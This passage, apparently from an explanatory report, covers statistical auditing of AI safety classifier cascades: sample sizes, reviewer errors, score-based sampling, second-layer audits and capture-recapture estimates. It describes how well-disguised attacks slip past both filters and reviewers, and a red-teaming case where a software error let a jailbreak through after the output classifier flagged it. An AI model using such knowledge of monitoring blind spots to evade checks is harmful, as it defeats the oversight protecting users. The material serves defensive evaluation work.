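| 0.1% | 27.1% | 92,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.5 million | 300,000 |
| 0.001% | 10% | 25 million | 3 million |

At 30 seconds per message, labelling 30,000 messages takes 250 hours. A cascade with a true miss rate of 5% would have only a 22% chance of passing that test, because a sample of this size would contain 1.5 misses on average. To pass reliably, a cascade needs a miss rate well below the 10% that the test is meant to rule out.

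#### Errors by the reviewers

When harm is rare, even careful reviewers can distort the estimate. If they wrongly label 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, then in a sample of 92,000 they would mark about 92 harmless messages along with the 25 real misses, making the estimate almost five times the true figure. A second review of every message marked harmful can remove most of these mistakes and adds only about 117 reviews.

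Harmful messages that reviewers fail to recognise are a more serious problem, because nobody looks at them again. A message disguised well enough to fool the filter may also fool a reviewer who sees only that message. Reviewers need to see the whole conversation, and in specialised fields they need expert knowledge.

#### Sampling by score

The operator can reduce the number of labels by sampling more heavily from messages that came close to the threshold. Suppose the 5% of cleared messages with the highest scores contain 200 of the 271 misses. With 20,000 labels, a simple random sample estimates the total number of misses with a standard error of about 116. Taking 10,000 labels from the high-scoring group and 10,000 from the rest reduces this to about 88. (Each miss has to count in proportion to the number of messages it represents, which is 5 in the first group and 95 in the second.)

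The improvement is modest because 71 of the misses have low scores. The second sample contains fewer than one of these on average, and each one it does contain adds 95 to the estimate. An operator who labelled only messages near the threshold would avoid this uncertainty but would never find the filter's most confident mistakes.

#### Using the second layer as an auditor

Running the second layer on a random sample of cleared traffic is much cheaper than human review. In Anthropic's production system, sampling 1% of cleared exchanges would send about 9,450 more exchanges per million to the second-layer classifier and raise the processing cost by about 17%. If the classifier flagged 0.1% of the sample, people would have to review nine or ten exchanges.

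This audit estimates how many exchanges the probe misses that the classifier would have caught. It should use the classifier's own score, since the weighted score could hide the disagreement when the probe's score is very low. The audit can't find exchanges that both layers would miss, so some human review of unflagged exchanges is still needed.

A related method estimates the total number of harmful messages by comparing two detectors that both run on all traffic. If one finds 700 harmful messages, the other finds 600, and 560 appear in both sets, the estimated total is $700 \times 600/560 = 750$, assuming the detectors' misses are independent. Together they found 740, so they seem to have missed only ten. But if they tend to miss the same messages, the true total could be 1,000. Like multiplying miss rates, the method then underestimates the misses because it assumes independence.

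#### What an audit can't reach

Some traffic isn't available for later review. OpenAI screens the conversations of business customers who have a zero-data-retention agreement, but it doesn't keep the model's responses. An audit of those conversations would have to happen while the system processes them, most likely with an automated classifier.

A random audit is also unlikely to reveal one skilled attacker. If that person sends 50 successful messages among a million, a sample of 30,000 will include 1.5 of them on average, with a 22% chance of including none. Even if reviewers find one, the estimated miss rate hardly changes, although those 50 messages could matter more than all the other misses combined.

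An operator can also plant known attacks in the live system, which tests the surrounding software as well as the classifiers. In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, one apparent universal jailbreak worked because of a software error. The output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but the system still sent up to 128 more tokens.
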